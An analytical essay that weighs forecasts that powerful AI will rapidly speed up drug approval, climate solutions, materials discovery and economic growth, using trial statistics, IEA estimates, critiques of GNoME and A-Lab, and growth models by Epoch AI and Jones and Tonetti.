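Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and he has replied to critics that very effective drugs need smaller trials. The statistics support this. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

Zasocitinib works so well that Takeda could have shown its effect with far fewer patients than it enrolled. About 70% of patients on the drug got clear or almost clear skin, against about 12% on placebo. By a standard formula, detecting a difference that large takes only around ten patients in each group, but Takeda enrolled 1,801 in the two trials. Showing that the drug clears skin completely more often than Sotyktu would have taken about 60 patients in each group, and Takeda enrolled 606 in total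 for that comparison.

Takeda needed the rest of the patients mostly to learn about safety. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, however well the drug works. pharmaphorum reports that Takeda's phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients. Some patients stayed on the drug for 60 weeks because doctors also wanted to know whether the benefit lasts.

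So the reply fails for psoriasis, which is common and rarely fatal, and which people may treat with a pill for decades. It is much stronger for deadly diseases, where patients will accept a risk of rare side effects. The phase 3 trial of daraxonrasib, a new pill for advanced pancreatic cancer, needed only 500 patients. Patients on the drug lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA approves first RAS-targeting drug for pancreatic cancer*. Amodei's list includes cancer, where his argument is strong, but also heart disease and the prevention of Alzheimer's, which would mean giving drugs to millions of people who feel well.

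### Quick reviews and slow patients

Daraxonrasib also shows how fast a regulator can approve a drug. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the FDA approved it on 26 August 2026, 40 days after the company applied. The FDA reviewed it under a programme that gives priority to drugs the agency considers important to the nation. The deadline for its decision was six and a half months away.

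The fast review saved only those six and a half months. Researchers have to follow at least some patients for 13.2 months to observe a median survival of that length, and the better a cancer drug works, the longer it takes to observe the median. In the worked example above, cutting review from a year to 40 days would add about 45 drugs to the decade's 500, while halving the length of trials would add more than twice as many.

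People who want drug development to go faster usually cite the COVID vaccines, which show the difference between the two kinds of delay even more clearly. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so better AI could have saved almost no time on design. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020, applied to the FDA on 20 November and received emergency authorisation on 11 December. The review took three weeks, while the trial took nearly four months, and it was that quick only because the companies recruited over 40,000 people in the middle of a pandemic. The main analysis relied on 170 infections. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to record that many.

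Amodei's two months would have been too short for the FDA, which wanted at least half of the participants to have had two months of follow-up after their second dose. The second dose came three weeks after the first, so meeting that rule alone took nearly three months. Dropping the rule might have saved many lives in 2020, and people can reasonably argue that the FDA should have done so, but it would have meant accepting less evidence, and no amount of intelligence can substitute for that evidence.

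Much of the time a trial takes is spent recruiting patients. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial should take about 37 months from the first dose to the main results, but each patient takes part for only 12 of them. Most of the other two years are spent finding patients. Generate Biomedicines gave its first asthma patient a dose in January 2026 and expects to be recruiting until 2028. More hospitals, simpler paperwork and AI that searches medical records for suitable patients could shorten both recruitment and the gaps between trials, such as the 25 months between rentosertib's. Halving the length of trials, as in the worked example, therefore looks feasible without any new biology.

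Going much further would take measurements that respond to treatment sooner. The FDA approved Merck's pill Lipfendra in July 2026 for lowering LDL cholesterol, which changes within weeks. Decades of trials had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks, so the FDA didn't have to wait to see whether patients on the pill had fewer of them. Most of the diseases in Amodei's forecast have no such measurement yet.

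Lipfendra went through the same priority programme as daraxonrasib. Fidler (2026), in *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*, calls the programme controversial. It works by moving a few drugs to the front of the queue, so if faster discovery brought the FDA five times as many applications, most of them would wait behind those few.

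## Could AI solve climate change?

Altman's phrase "fixing the climate" combines three claims: AI will make existing systems more efficient, it will invent better clean technology, and the new technology will replace the old in time. Warming will continue until people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air faster than they remove it, so a fix has to bring net emissions to about zero. The main estimates are that AI could cut global emissions 4% to 10% by 2035, even if nearly everything goes well.

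### What could AI save by 2035?

*AI and climate change*, part of the 2025 report *Energy and AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives examples of what existing AI tools can do. It estimates that better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy. Better routes and driving can make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient, and a better fuel mix can improve the efficiency of cement production by more than 2%.

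If industry, transport and buildings adopted such tools widely, they would emit 1,400 million tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2035, equal to 4% of the world's emissions from burning fuel in 2024. The agency puts the savings from existing AI at around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, a figure quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The estimate leaves out any possible breakthroughs from AI.

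Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, get a much larger number, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from just three sectors that produce about half of the world's greenhouse gases. They gave each of the main clean technologies a combined score for price, appeal and ease of access. They then converted each score into a market share using an S-curve, because new products usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They did this for 2035 with and without AI to estimate how much AI would add to adoption. They estimated gains in efficiency separately.

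| Sector | What AI does in the estimate | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gets up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and cheaper, raising their share from 8–14% to 18–50% | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourages shared trips, finds cheaper batteries and picks better sites for chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |

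Food accounts for almost the whole gap between the low and high totals. The high total requires alternative proteins to take half of the meat and dairy market within about a decade. The power estimate also looks high. AI can't change the weather, so much of the gain has to come from wasting less of the output. If all of it did, grids would have to be wasting a sixth of their solar and wind power today, and most waste far less. Outsiders can't easily check the calculation because the data are not public.

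The two estimates also measure different things. Stern and colleagues count new proteins and new battery materials, which are inventions, while the IEA counts only tools that companies can already buy.

### Why the actual savings will probably be smaller

Both estimates describe what could be saved if people adopted the tools. The IEA warns that nothing at present ensures widespread adoption and that the total effect in 2035 "could be marginal". In the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Much equipment also has no digital connection, so software cannot control it.

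Savings also shrink when people respond by using more, which economists call a rebound effect. If a car uses 10% less fuel per kilometre and its owner then drives 10% further, only 1% of the fuel is saved. Self-driving cars could increase emissions by attracting passengers from trains and buses. AI itself is an example. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people use AI, and tasks such as generating video or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

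Data centres emit about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year through the electricity they use, and the IEA expects about 350 million in 2035. If the world achieved a third of the potential 1,400 million tonnes of savings, and rebound effects cancelled a quarter of that, the remaining 350 million tonnes would only just offset the data centres' expected 2035 emissions. This comparison slightly understates AI's net benefit, because data centres also handle email, films and everything else online. Stern and colleagues allow for higher data-centre emissions, 400 to 1,600 million tonnes, but leave out rebound effects.

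Economic growth could matter more than either. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates that AI could save about 13 exajoules in 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. If AI made the world richer, the extra growth would raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. AI could therefore easily increase energy use overall, and the effect on emissions would depend on how clean the extra energy was. The agency expects energy policy and technology to affect demand far more than AI-driven growth does.

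IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia concluded that fears that AI will greatly worsen climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it. That seems right for current AI tools, but a forecast about powerful AI has to be based mainly on what it could invent.

### Hundreds of thousands of new crystals

Materials science is a promising field for AI inventions because better batteries, solar cells and catalysts often depend on finding a better compound, and computers can calculate many of a compound's properties before anyone makes it.

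In 2023 Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME to search for stable crystals, meaning crystals whose atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI model predicted which candidates were stable, a slower physics calculation checked the predictions, and researchers trained the next version of the model on the results. The share of the model's picks that passed the physics calculation rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% after six rounds.

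The search found 2.2 million structures that looked more stable than the known alternatives. Of these, 381,000 still looked stable when also compared with one another. About 48,000 stable crystals were known before. The new structures included 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might be useful in batteries. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so at least some of the predictions describe real compounds.

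Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once new, believable and useful. Ten entries they picked at random all matched structure types that chemists already knew. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the total, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which hardly anyone could use.

Cheetham and Seshadri's most important objection is that GNoME's calculations don't account for disorder. The calculations apply at absolute zero, where two similar metals can each take their own fixed places in a crystal. At the temperatures of a real furnace, the metals usually mix at random, so a predicted "new" crystal may be a mixture that chemists have known about for decades. The two researchers still welcomed the idea of a larger catalogue, because most breakthroughs in materials have come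 from exploring compounds that somebody had already described.

### What happened when laboratories tried to make them

The A-Lab at Berkeley, also announced in 2023, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. AI software plans the recipes and interprets the measurements. The lab's developers first reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the A-Lab compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. The software had often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search of the standard database of known crystals that found close matches for all 43 A-Lab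 products in seconds. Two of the 43 were made with human help.

The A-Lab team partly conceded to its critics in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and called the other four inconclusive. The amended abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets. The team still counts partly disordered versions of the target compounds as successes, which is why it can report 36 even though its critics find no discoveries.

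In a stricter test published in November 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases (not GNoME's) list as stable or nearly so. Only three were new compounds with an ordered structure that a database had predicted to be stable. At least half the atoms in each of the three are platinum, so these compounds are unlikely to make energy cheaper.

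The failures followed a pattern, however. Eleven of the 34 candidates had a low predicted risk of disorder and passed two stability calculations. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered structure at the right composition, though not always the predicted one, and none of the other 23 did. If this filter works on new candidates, researchers could avoid most of the wasted experiments without any new physics. But Di Gianluca and colleagues found this pattern in the same 34 results, so it still needs an independent test.

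With so many candidate materials, choosing which to make matters a great deal. At the A-Lab's original pace, trying to make each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals once would take about 310 years. A hundred such laboratories could do it in a little over three years, but researchers would still not know which compounds were useful.

### Is there a better battery yet?

The Berkeley group has since built a second robotic laboratory, for materials that degrade in air. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solid electrolytes, which carry lithium ions inside a battery and could replace the flammable liquid electrolytes used today. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 studied earlier results and proposed what to make next.

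The laboratory made and tested 352 samples. One of the agents' first 75 proposals (1.33%) produced a sample that was both reasonably pure and reasonably conductive, compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%). That increase could easily be luck. To count as conductive, a sample also only had to exceed 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre, while developers of practical batteries usually want at least 1.

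Heating the samples limits the pace far more than the AI's decision-making does. The robots spend a little over an hour handling each sample, but a round of heating takes about 21 hours. With two furnaces that hold six samples each, 352 samples need at least 26 days of heating, even if the AI makes every decision instantly. More furnaces would shorten that time, and better guesses would reduce the number of samples needed.

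Other automated laboratories have made more progress by improving a known type of material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a robotic system that ran 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that give off light. Rainbow improved the crystals' brightness and colour purity at six target colours, then made them in batches 30 times as large.

Turning a good material into a product can take far longer than finding it. *Born-Qualified* (Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. A recipe may need equipment that no factory has, or be affordable only by the milligram. Lithium-sulfur batteries promised roughly ten times the capacity of lithium-ion ones. Researchers concentrated on capacity in small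 test cells over 50 to 200 charges, but the cells wear out faster after about 100 charges. In practice the advantage is about twofold, and few people use the batteries.

Spurgeon and colleagues want automated laboratories to consider cost, durability and ease of manufacture from the start. AI might be good at this, since it can weigh many requirements at once. But it would need data from factories, and some of the tests are slow. A battery meant to last 15 years has to pass ageing tests, which engineers can speed up with heat and fast charging but can't skip.

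### How quickly can new equipment replace old?

Suppose AI invents a perfect clean power station tomorrow. If power stations last 30 years, owners replace about one thirtieth of them each year. Even if every replacement is the new kind from the first day, the new kind will make up only about a third of all power stations after ten years.

A real invention would start more slowly. The table shows what happens if the product takes five years to reach the market and its share of sales then grows by ten percentage points a year instead of jumping to 100%. The lifetimes are round numbers.

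| Lifetime of the equipment | Share replaced after ten years: every sale from day one | Every sale from year five | Growing share of sales from year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (some appliances) | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 15 years (cars) | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 30 years (power stations) | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| 50 years (buildings) | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |

In a country that keeps building power stations to meet growing demand, clean ones would make up more than a third of the total after ten years, but two thirds of the original stations would still be running and emitting.

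Owners could scrap old equipment early, but replacing all power stations in ten years would mean buying new ones at three times the normal rate. The factories that make them would then get almost no replacement orders for the next 20 years, which makes those factories a risky investment without government support.

Slow turnover of equipment makes it very unlikely that the climate could be fixed within ten years, unless owners scrap a lot of equipment that still works or carbon removal grows enormously. This doesn't refute Altman, who gave no date for fixing the climate.

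### Which obstacles could invention remove?

Better technology could help most by lowering costs. Suppose a new clean plant produces electricity for $50 a megawatt-hour, including the cost of building it, and a new gas plant for $70. Anyone who needs a new plant will choose the clean one. But the owner of an existing gas plant has already paid to build it and may spend only $40 a megawatt-hour on fuel and upkeep, so the old plant keeps running. If AI helped to cut the price of clean electricity to $30, closing the gas plant early would save money, and the switch to clean power would no longer have to wait for the plant to reach the end of its 30-year lifetime.

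Delays in permits and grid connections are harder to solve with new inventions, and they already affect the AI industry. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, yet developers of American data centres are planning their own gas-fired power because grid connections take too long. AI could speed up the paperwork and help existing power lines carry more electricity, as the IEA suggests, but communities would still have to consent to new lines.

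Money also goes to the wrong places for reasons unrelated to technology. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Investors see projects there as risky, partly because they have little information, so borrowing is expensive. AI could improve the information, but it would not fix unstable currencies or unpredictable government policy.

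Stern and colleagues expect AI to have little effect on how fast solar and wind power spread, because both are already cheap and attractive. This supports the view that the world mostly needs to build what it already has. But Stern and colleagues also cite a 2021 International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The agency lowered that share to about 35% in 2023. By either estimate, existing technology could deliver more than half of the cuts, but reaching net zero still requires inventions, for example in steel, cement and long-distance flight.

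### Cheap energy and carbon removal

An optimist could grant all of this but reply that very cheap clean energy would weaken most of the obstacles at once. It would make scrapping fossil-fuel equipment early profitable, and poor countries would choose it without climate policies. AI companies are already helping to pay for the early stages. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the technology sector signed about 40% of that year's corporate contracts for renewable power. The sector's conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors have grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts since the end of 2024. Few such reactors exist yet, and the buyers can still withdraw, but the agreements offer the early customers that new technologies usually lack.

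Cheap energy would also make it easier to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Removal avoids the turnover problem, because old equipment can keep running in the meantime, and it is one of the few ways to undo past emissions. The physical minimum is about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy per tonne captured. Capturing the 35 billion tonnes that the world emits each year from burning fuel would therefore take at least about 4,200 terawatt-hours, or roughly 13% of the electricity that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. Existing machines need more than ten times the minimum, so better chemistry could save a great deal of energy, and AI is well suited to finding it.

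Somebody would still have to build the machines, store the gas and pay for it. At $100 a tonne, a common target that is far below today's prices, removing a year's fuel emissions would cost $3.5 trillion, around 3% of the world's economic output. A cheaper solar panel makes money for whoever installs it, but the benefit of removing a tonne of carbon dioxide is spread over everyone on Earth. Companies will remove it on a large scale only if governments pay them or force them to, and governments would have to agree on how to share the cost.

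## What would faster discovery be worth?

Research has a milder version of the funding problem that affects carbon removal. A company that makes a discovery profits from it for some years, but then competitors copy it or the patent runs out, and most of the gain goes to other people.

A discovery raises income when people use it to produce more with the same labour and equipment. Medical discoveries can also lengthen lives without adding much to anyone's income. Economists disagree about how much a tenfold speed-up in research would be worth, and some expect AI to make the world richer mainly by doing ordinary jobs.

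### The case for ordinary jobs

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is a reply to Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, who all present scientific progress as the main benefit of AI. It starts from where growth has come from. American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
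|---|---|---|
| More equipment and buildings per worker | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Private research and development | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research and development | 0.2 | 10% |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | about 0.55 | 30% |

Epoch AI argues that if research explains only a fifth of growth, it would be strange to use most AI for research. The economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. AI that could do any job would therefore add most by doing common jobs, and the larger economy would reinvest in more machines. Growth might eventually be at least ten times as fast as today. Companies also capture only part of the value of their research, which gives them another reason to use AI elsewhere.

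The second half of the argument is that research takes more than reasoning. An American survey of occupations lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and Epoch AI judged that reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. An AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Epoch AI expects AI to take over much ordinary work before it fully takes over research.

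Events in some fields have already contradicted this argument. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and agents came to work more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation, before anyone had automated shops or building sites. Some of the tasks that Epoch AI ruled out, such as planning studies, require sustained, organised work rather than manual work, and agents have become much better at that. The argument is stronger for laboratory science, because a robot that could prepare tissue samples as reliably as a technician could probably do a lot of other manual work.

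### What the accounting leaves out

The usual reply is that the gains from research accumulate. A machine that does a clerk's job produces one clerk's work, and only while it runs, whereas a better way to make batteries can be used in every battery factory, year after year, and later inventors can build on it.

Growth accounting understates research's contribution because it counts new equipment as a separate source of growth, even when research made that equipment worth buying. In the standard textbook model, with labour accounting for 60% of output, a 1% rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7%, once companies have added the equipment to match. Research then explains about 0.7 of the 1.9 percentage points of growth, or 35% instead of 20%.

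In answer to a related objection, Epoch AI assumes for the sake of argument that all productivity growth comes from research, as Bloom and colleagues do. Even then, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour. But 1% more research costs far less than 1% more labour, so research would raise output several times as much per dollar. Epoch AI's own accounting contains a similar hint, since public research contributes as much to growth as private research for about a third of the money.

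The first million AI workers might well do more good in research than in office work. Most of the total benefit could still come from office work, because there is much more of it to do and the returns to research fall as more researchers join.

Market value understates the benefits of discovery most in health. GDP includes what people pay for a drug but not the extra years they live. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth.

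By a rough calculation, preventing a tenth of American cancer deaths would be worth $600 billion a year. That equals around 2% of American GDP, though most of the value would never appear in GDP. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and the calculation values each death prevented at $10 million. The Stanford economist Chad Jones uses this value of a statistical life in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) to work out how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. It means that people would typically pay about $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. The true value of preventing these cancer deaths is probably lower, because most people who die of cancer are old and have fewer years to lose.

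If nobody pays for a benefit, companies have less reason to pursue it, however valuable it is, so Epoch AI may still be right about where companies will use AI. But AI's revenue will then be a poor guide to what its discoveries are worth, and the amount of discovery will depend partly on what governments decide to fund.

### Infinite software, 2% richer

Chad Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, is also sceptical of rapid growth, but for a different reason. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that trend. He thinks growth might have slowed without them.

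Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with "weak links". They treat the whole economy the way Benjamin Jones treats a research project, as a set of tasks that are all essential. In their model, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It measures the same thing as θ on a different scale. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a θ of −1, and their preferred σ of 0.3 corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, which means even stronger bottlenecks.

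Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All thinking work, taken as half of labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 240% |

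Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is 0.5, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. The gain is limited because software can't fully replace other inputs, such as nurses in a hospital.

The second row probably understates the gain, because "nothing else changes" means that everyone who used to do thinking work stays idle after machines take it over. If these people moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 78% instead of 19%. Many accountants would not do an electrician's job as well as current electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two. The simulations in the same paper do let people move.

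The best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. But the data come from a 2024 release, which predates much of the recent spending on AI chips.

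### Two simulations

The 2% gain is a one-off, and the estimate leaves out the possibility that better machines produce more ideas, which produce better machines. Jones and Tonetti add this loop to their model. In the model, machines take over each task once they become cheaper than people, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and ideas get harder to find. People improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year.

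The two main scenarios differ in how fast machines improve. These are the results from the March 2026 version:

| | History continues | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year, as in American business since 1950 | 9.5 percentage points a year, as in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017 |
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
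| Income compared with steady growth at the old rate | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In May, Chad Jones presented updated figures in which growth in the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% a year by 2040. At that rate income doubles in less than six years. In the same scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the result still shows that weak links in this model delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

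The slow scenario also has three versions: machines eventually do everything, people always keep a few tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. All three look almost the same for 75 years. If history is a good guide to the speed of automation, people who disagree about whether AI will ever run a kindergarten should therefore make nearly the same forecast for 2060.

Neither scenario works well as a forecast for specific years. The fast one begins in 2020 with growth already above 4%, but American income has grown much more slowly since then, apart from the rebound after the pandemic. If the same path began in 2027, growth would reach 13% in about 2047.

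The slow one depends on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks that machines had taken over at various dates. For American business, the estimates are about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and test what happens if automation was only half as fast. The minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve then falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. I would not put much weight on the difference between 2.5% and, say, 3.5% growth in 2075.

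### Are the weak links really that weak?

A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor heard Chad Jones speak and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The two disagree mainly about how soon machines can do general physical work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and argues that the model would predict fast growth under such assumptions.

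That last point is right, because the model does give an explosion if machines can do every task. The evidence for 2030 is weaker. It is largely METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer computer tasks, which the blogger extends to physical tasks. Robots also have to be built, and the price of an industrial robot has halved only about every 13 years, according to Kording and Marinescu's figures.

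Bayesian Investor goes too far in also arguing that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The next weak link might be energy, as the post suggests, and σ would then determine how much a shortage of energy held back everything else. At 30% growth the economy doubles every 2.6 years. It would have to add power stations, mines and factories at roughly the same pace, unless production came to rely on them far less. Jones and Tonetti's model includes only machines and people, not land or minerals, so in that respect it is too favourable to fast growth.

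The blogger's other complaint is that the list of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by defining tasks broadly. Tilling the soil is one task whether a farmer uses an ox or a satellite-guided tractor, and new inventions appear as better ways of doing old tasks. They also tried a version with entirely new products and got many of the same predictions. But a fixed list makes it impossible to drop a task altogether, which is often how people get around a bottleneck. AlphaFold, for example, let many biologists skip an experiment instead of having to speed it up.

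Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, was responding to the January version of the paper, in which Jones and Tonetti found that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration. That version didn't have the fast scenario, which answers part of the criticism. Several of Coey's objections still apply:

- **Aiming at bottlenecks.** In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, the slowest tasks become the most profitable ones to automate. This is a good objection, though inventors had the same incentive in the past, so the historical data already include some of the effect.
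- **AI that improves AI.** The model has a single stock of ideas, so a better way to train AI counts the same as a better tractor. It cannot represent the loop that may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.
- **Digital workers.** Coey suggests adding a third kind of worker, which companies could multiply quickly by investing in AI. I think this changes less than it seems to, because the model already allows machines to replace people completely at a task. What would change is how quickly companies could add them.
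- **Parameters from the past.** AI could help scientists to combine old ideas and choose better experiments, so research might not get harder at the old rate.

None of these shows how much faster growth would be, and Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Still, all but the third give a reason to treat the slow scenario as a forecast for AI that turns out to be an ordinary technology. The scenario is a weak test of what Amodei's powerful AI would do.

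Experts would probably still disagree about AI's economic effects even if they agreed about how fast AI will improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

### Averaging down twice

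Bottlenecks hold back research within a field, and then uneven progress between fields holds back the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". It matters for any forecast that expects mathematics and software to advance much faster than medicine and construction.

Suppose half of the economy gets a century of progress in a decade and the other half gets the usual ten years. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 1.25% a year, productivity rises 3.5-fold in the first half and 1.13-fold in the second. The economy as a whole gets 55 years of progress if the two halves can substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1), about 43 years with a harmonic average (σ = 0.5), and about 31 years with Chad Jones's σ of 0.3.

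Industries that improve slowly take a growing share of spending, because people who can buy software for almost nothing spend the savings on things that are still expensive, such as housing and care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is why faster progress in the same few industries adds less and less to overall growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that fast fields would make up for slow ones, but these numbers suggest they would only partly do so. The second averaging matters less, though, if the goal is a particular discovery rather than a higher average income. For example, a malaria vaccine would save just as many lives even if builders became no more productive.

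### What a modest speed-up would bring

Benjamin Jones thinks a tenfold speed-up is a needlessly high bar. He estimates that total factor productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and asks what would happen if AI raised this to 2.6%. He calls AI that could do this "economically meaningful" rather than transformative.

| Years at the new rate | Growth at 1.8% a year | Growth at 2.6% a year | Extra gain |
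|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20-fold | 1.29-fold | 8% |
| 30 | 1.71-fold | 2.16-fold | 26% |
| 150 | 14.5-fold | 47-fold | 220% |

After 150 years, people would be more than three times as rich as they would have been at the old rate. Growth at the old rate took the world from the early days of electric light to smartphones over a similar period. In the decade that Amodei writes about, however, they would become only 8% richer than at the old rate, which would be easy to miss among recessions and revisions to the statistics.

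Going from 1.8% to 2.6% requires only a 1.44-fold speed-up. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, that is exactly the largest speed-up AI could produce if it became infinitely good at half of the tasks machines do today and took over none of the tasks humans do. So even a fairly pessimistic view of AI in research seems to allow an enormous payoff.

Growth of 2.6% is hard to sustain for 150 years because fishing out means that any single improvement in research raises growth only temporarily. In the formula from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with β at 2.4, a one-time 44% boost to research eventually leaves technology only about 16% more advanced than it would have been. To get the threefold gain, AI has to keep making research more productive throughout the 150 years.

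## How have earlier predictions of this kind turned out?

Politicians, scientists and companies have promised medical revolutions several times since 1970, and have mostly missed their dates. Forecasts of what AI could do in mathematics were too pessimistic, in one case by more than twenty years. One possible explanation is that people underrate what machines can work out and overrate how soon the answers will help patients. This fits many of the best-known predictions, but there are important exceptions.

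### Four medical promises

In December 1969, a lobby group took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and suggested doing it by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, was no lower in 1976 than in 1971, and it rose until 1991. It has fallen since then, but is still less than a third below its 1971 level.

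The campaign failed because nobody in 1971 knew what made a cell cancerous. Researchers did not show until 1976 that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus came from the normal DNA of animals. Some cancers did become curable soon afterwards. Advanced testicular cancer used to kill most patients, but most are now cured with cisplatin, a drug introduced in the late 1970s.

When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, the first treatments about five years later, and a complete transformation of medicine in another 15 or 20 years.

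Sequencing machines improved more than almost anyone had hoped, cutting the cost of sequencing a genome from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. But a 2010 study of 19,000 women found that adding 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease to ordinary risk factors did not improve predictions of the disease. Collins was partly right, since genetics now guides the treatment of many cancers and some rare diseases. For most common diseases, the delay came in getting from an idea to a tested result, because a list of genes doesn't show which ones a drug should target.

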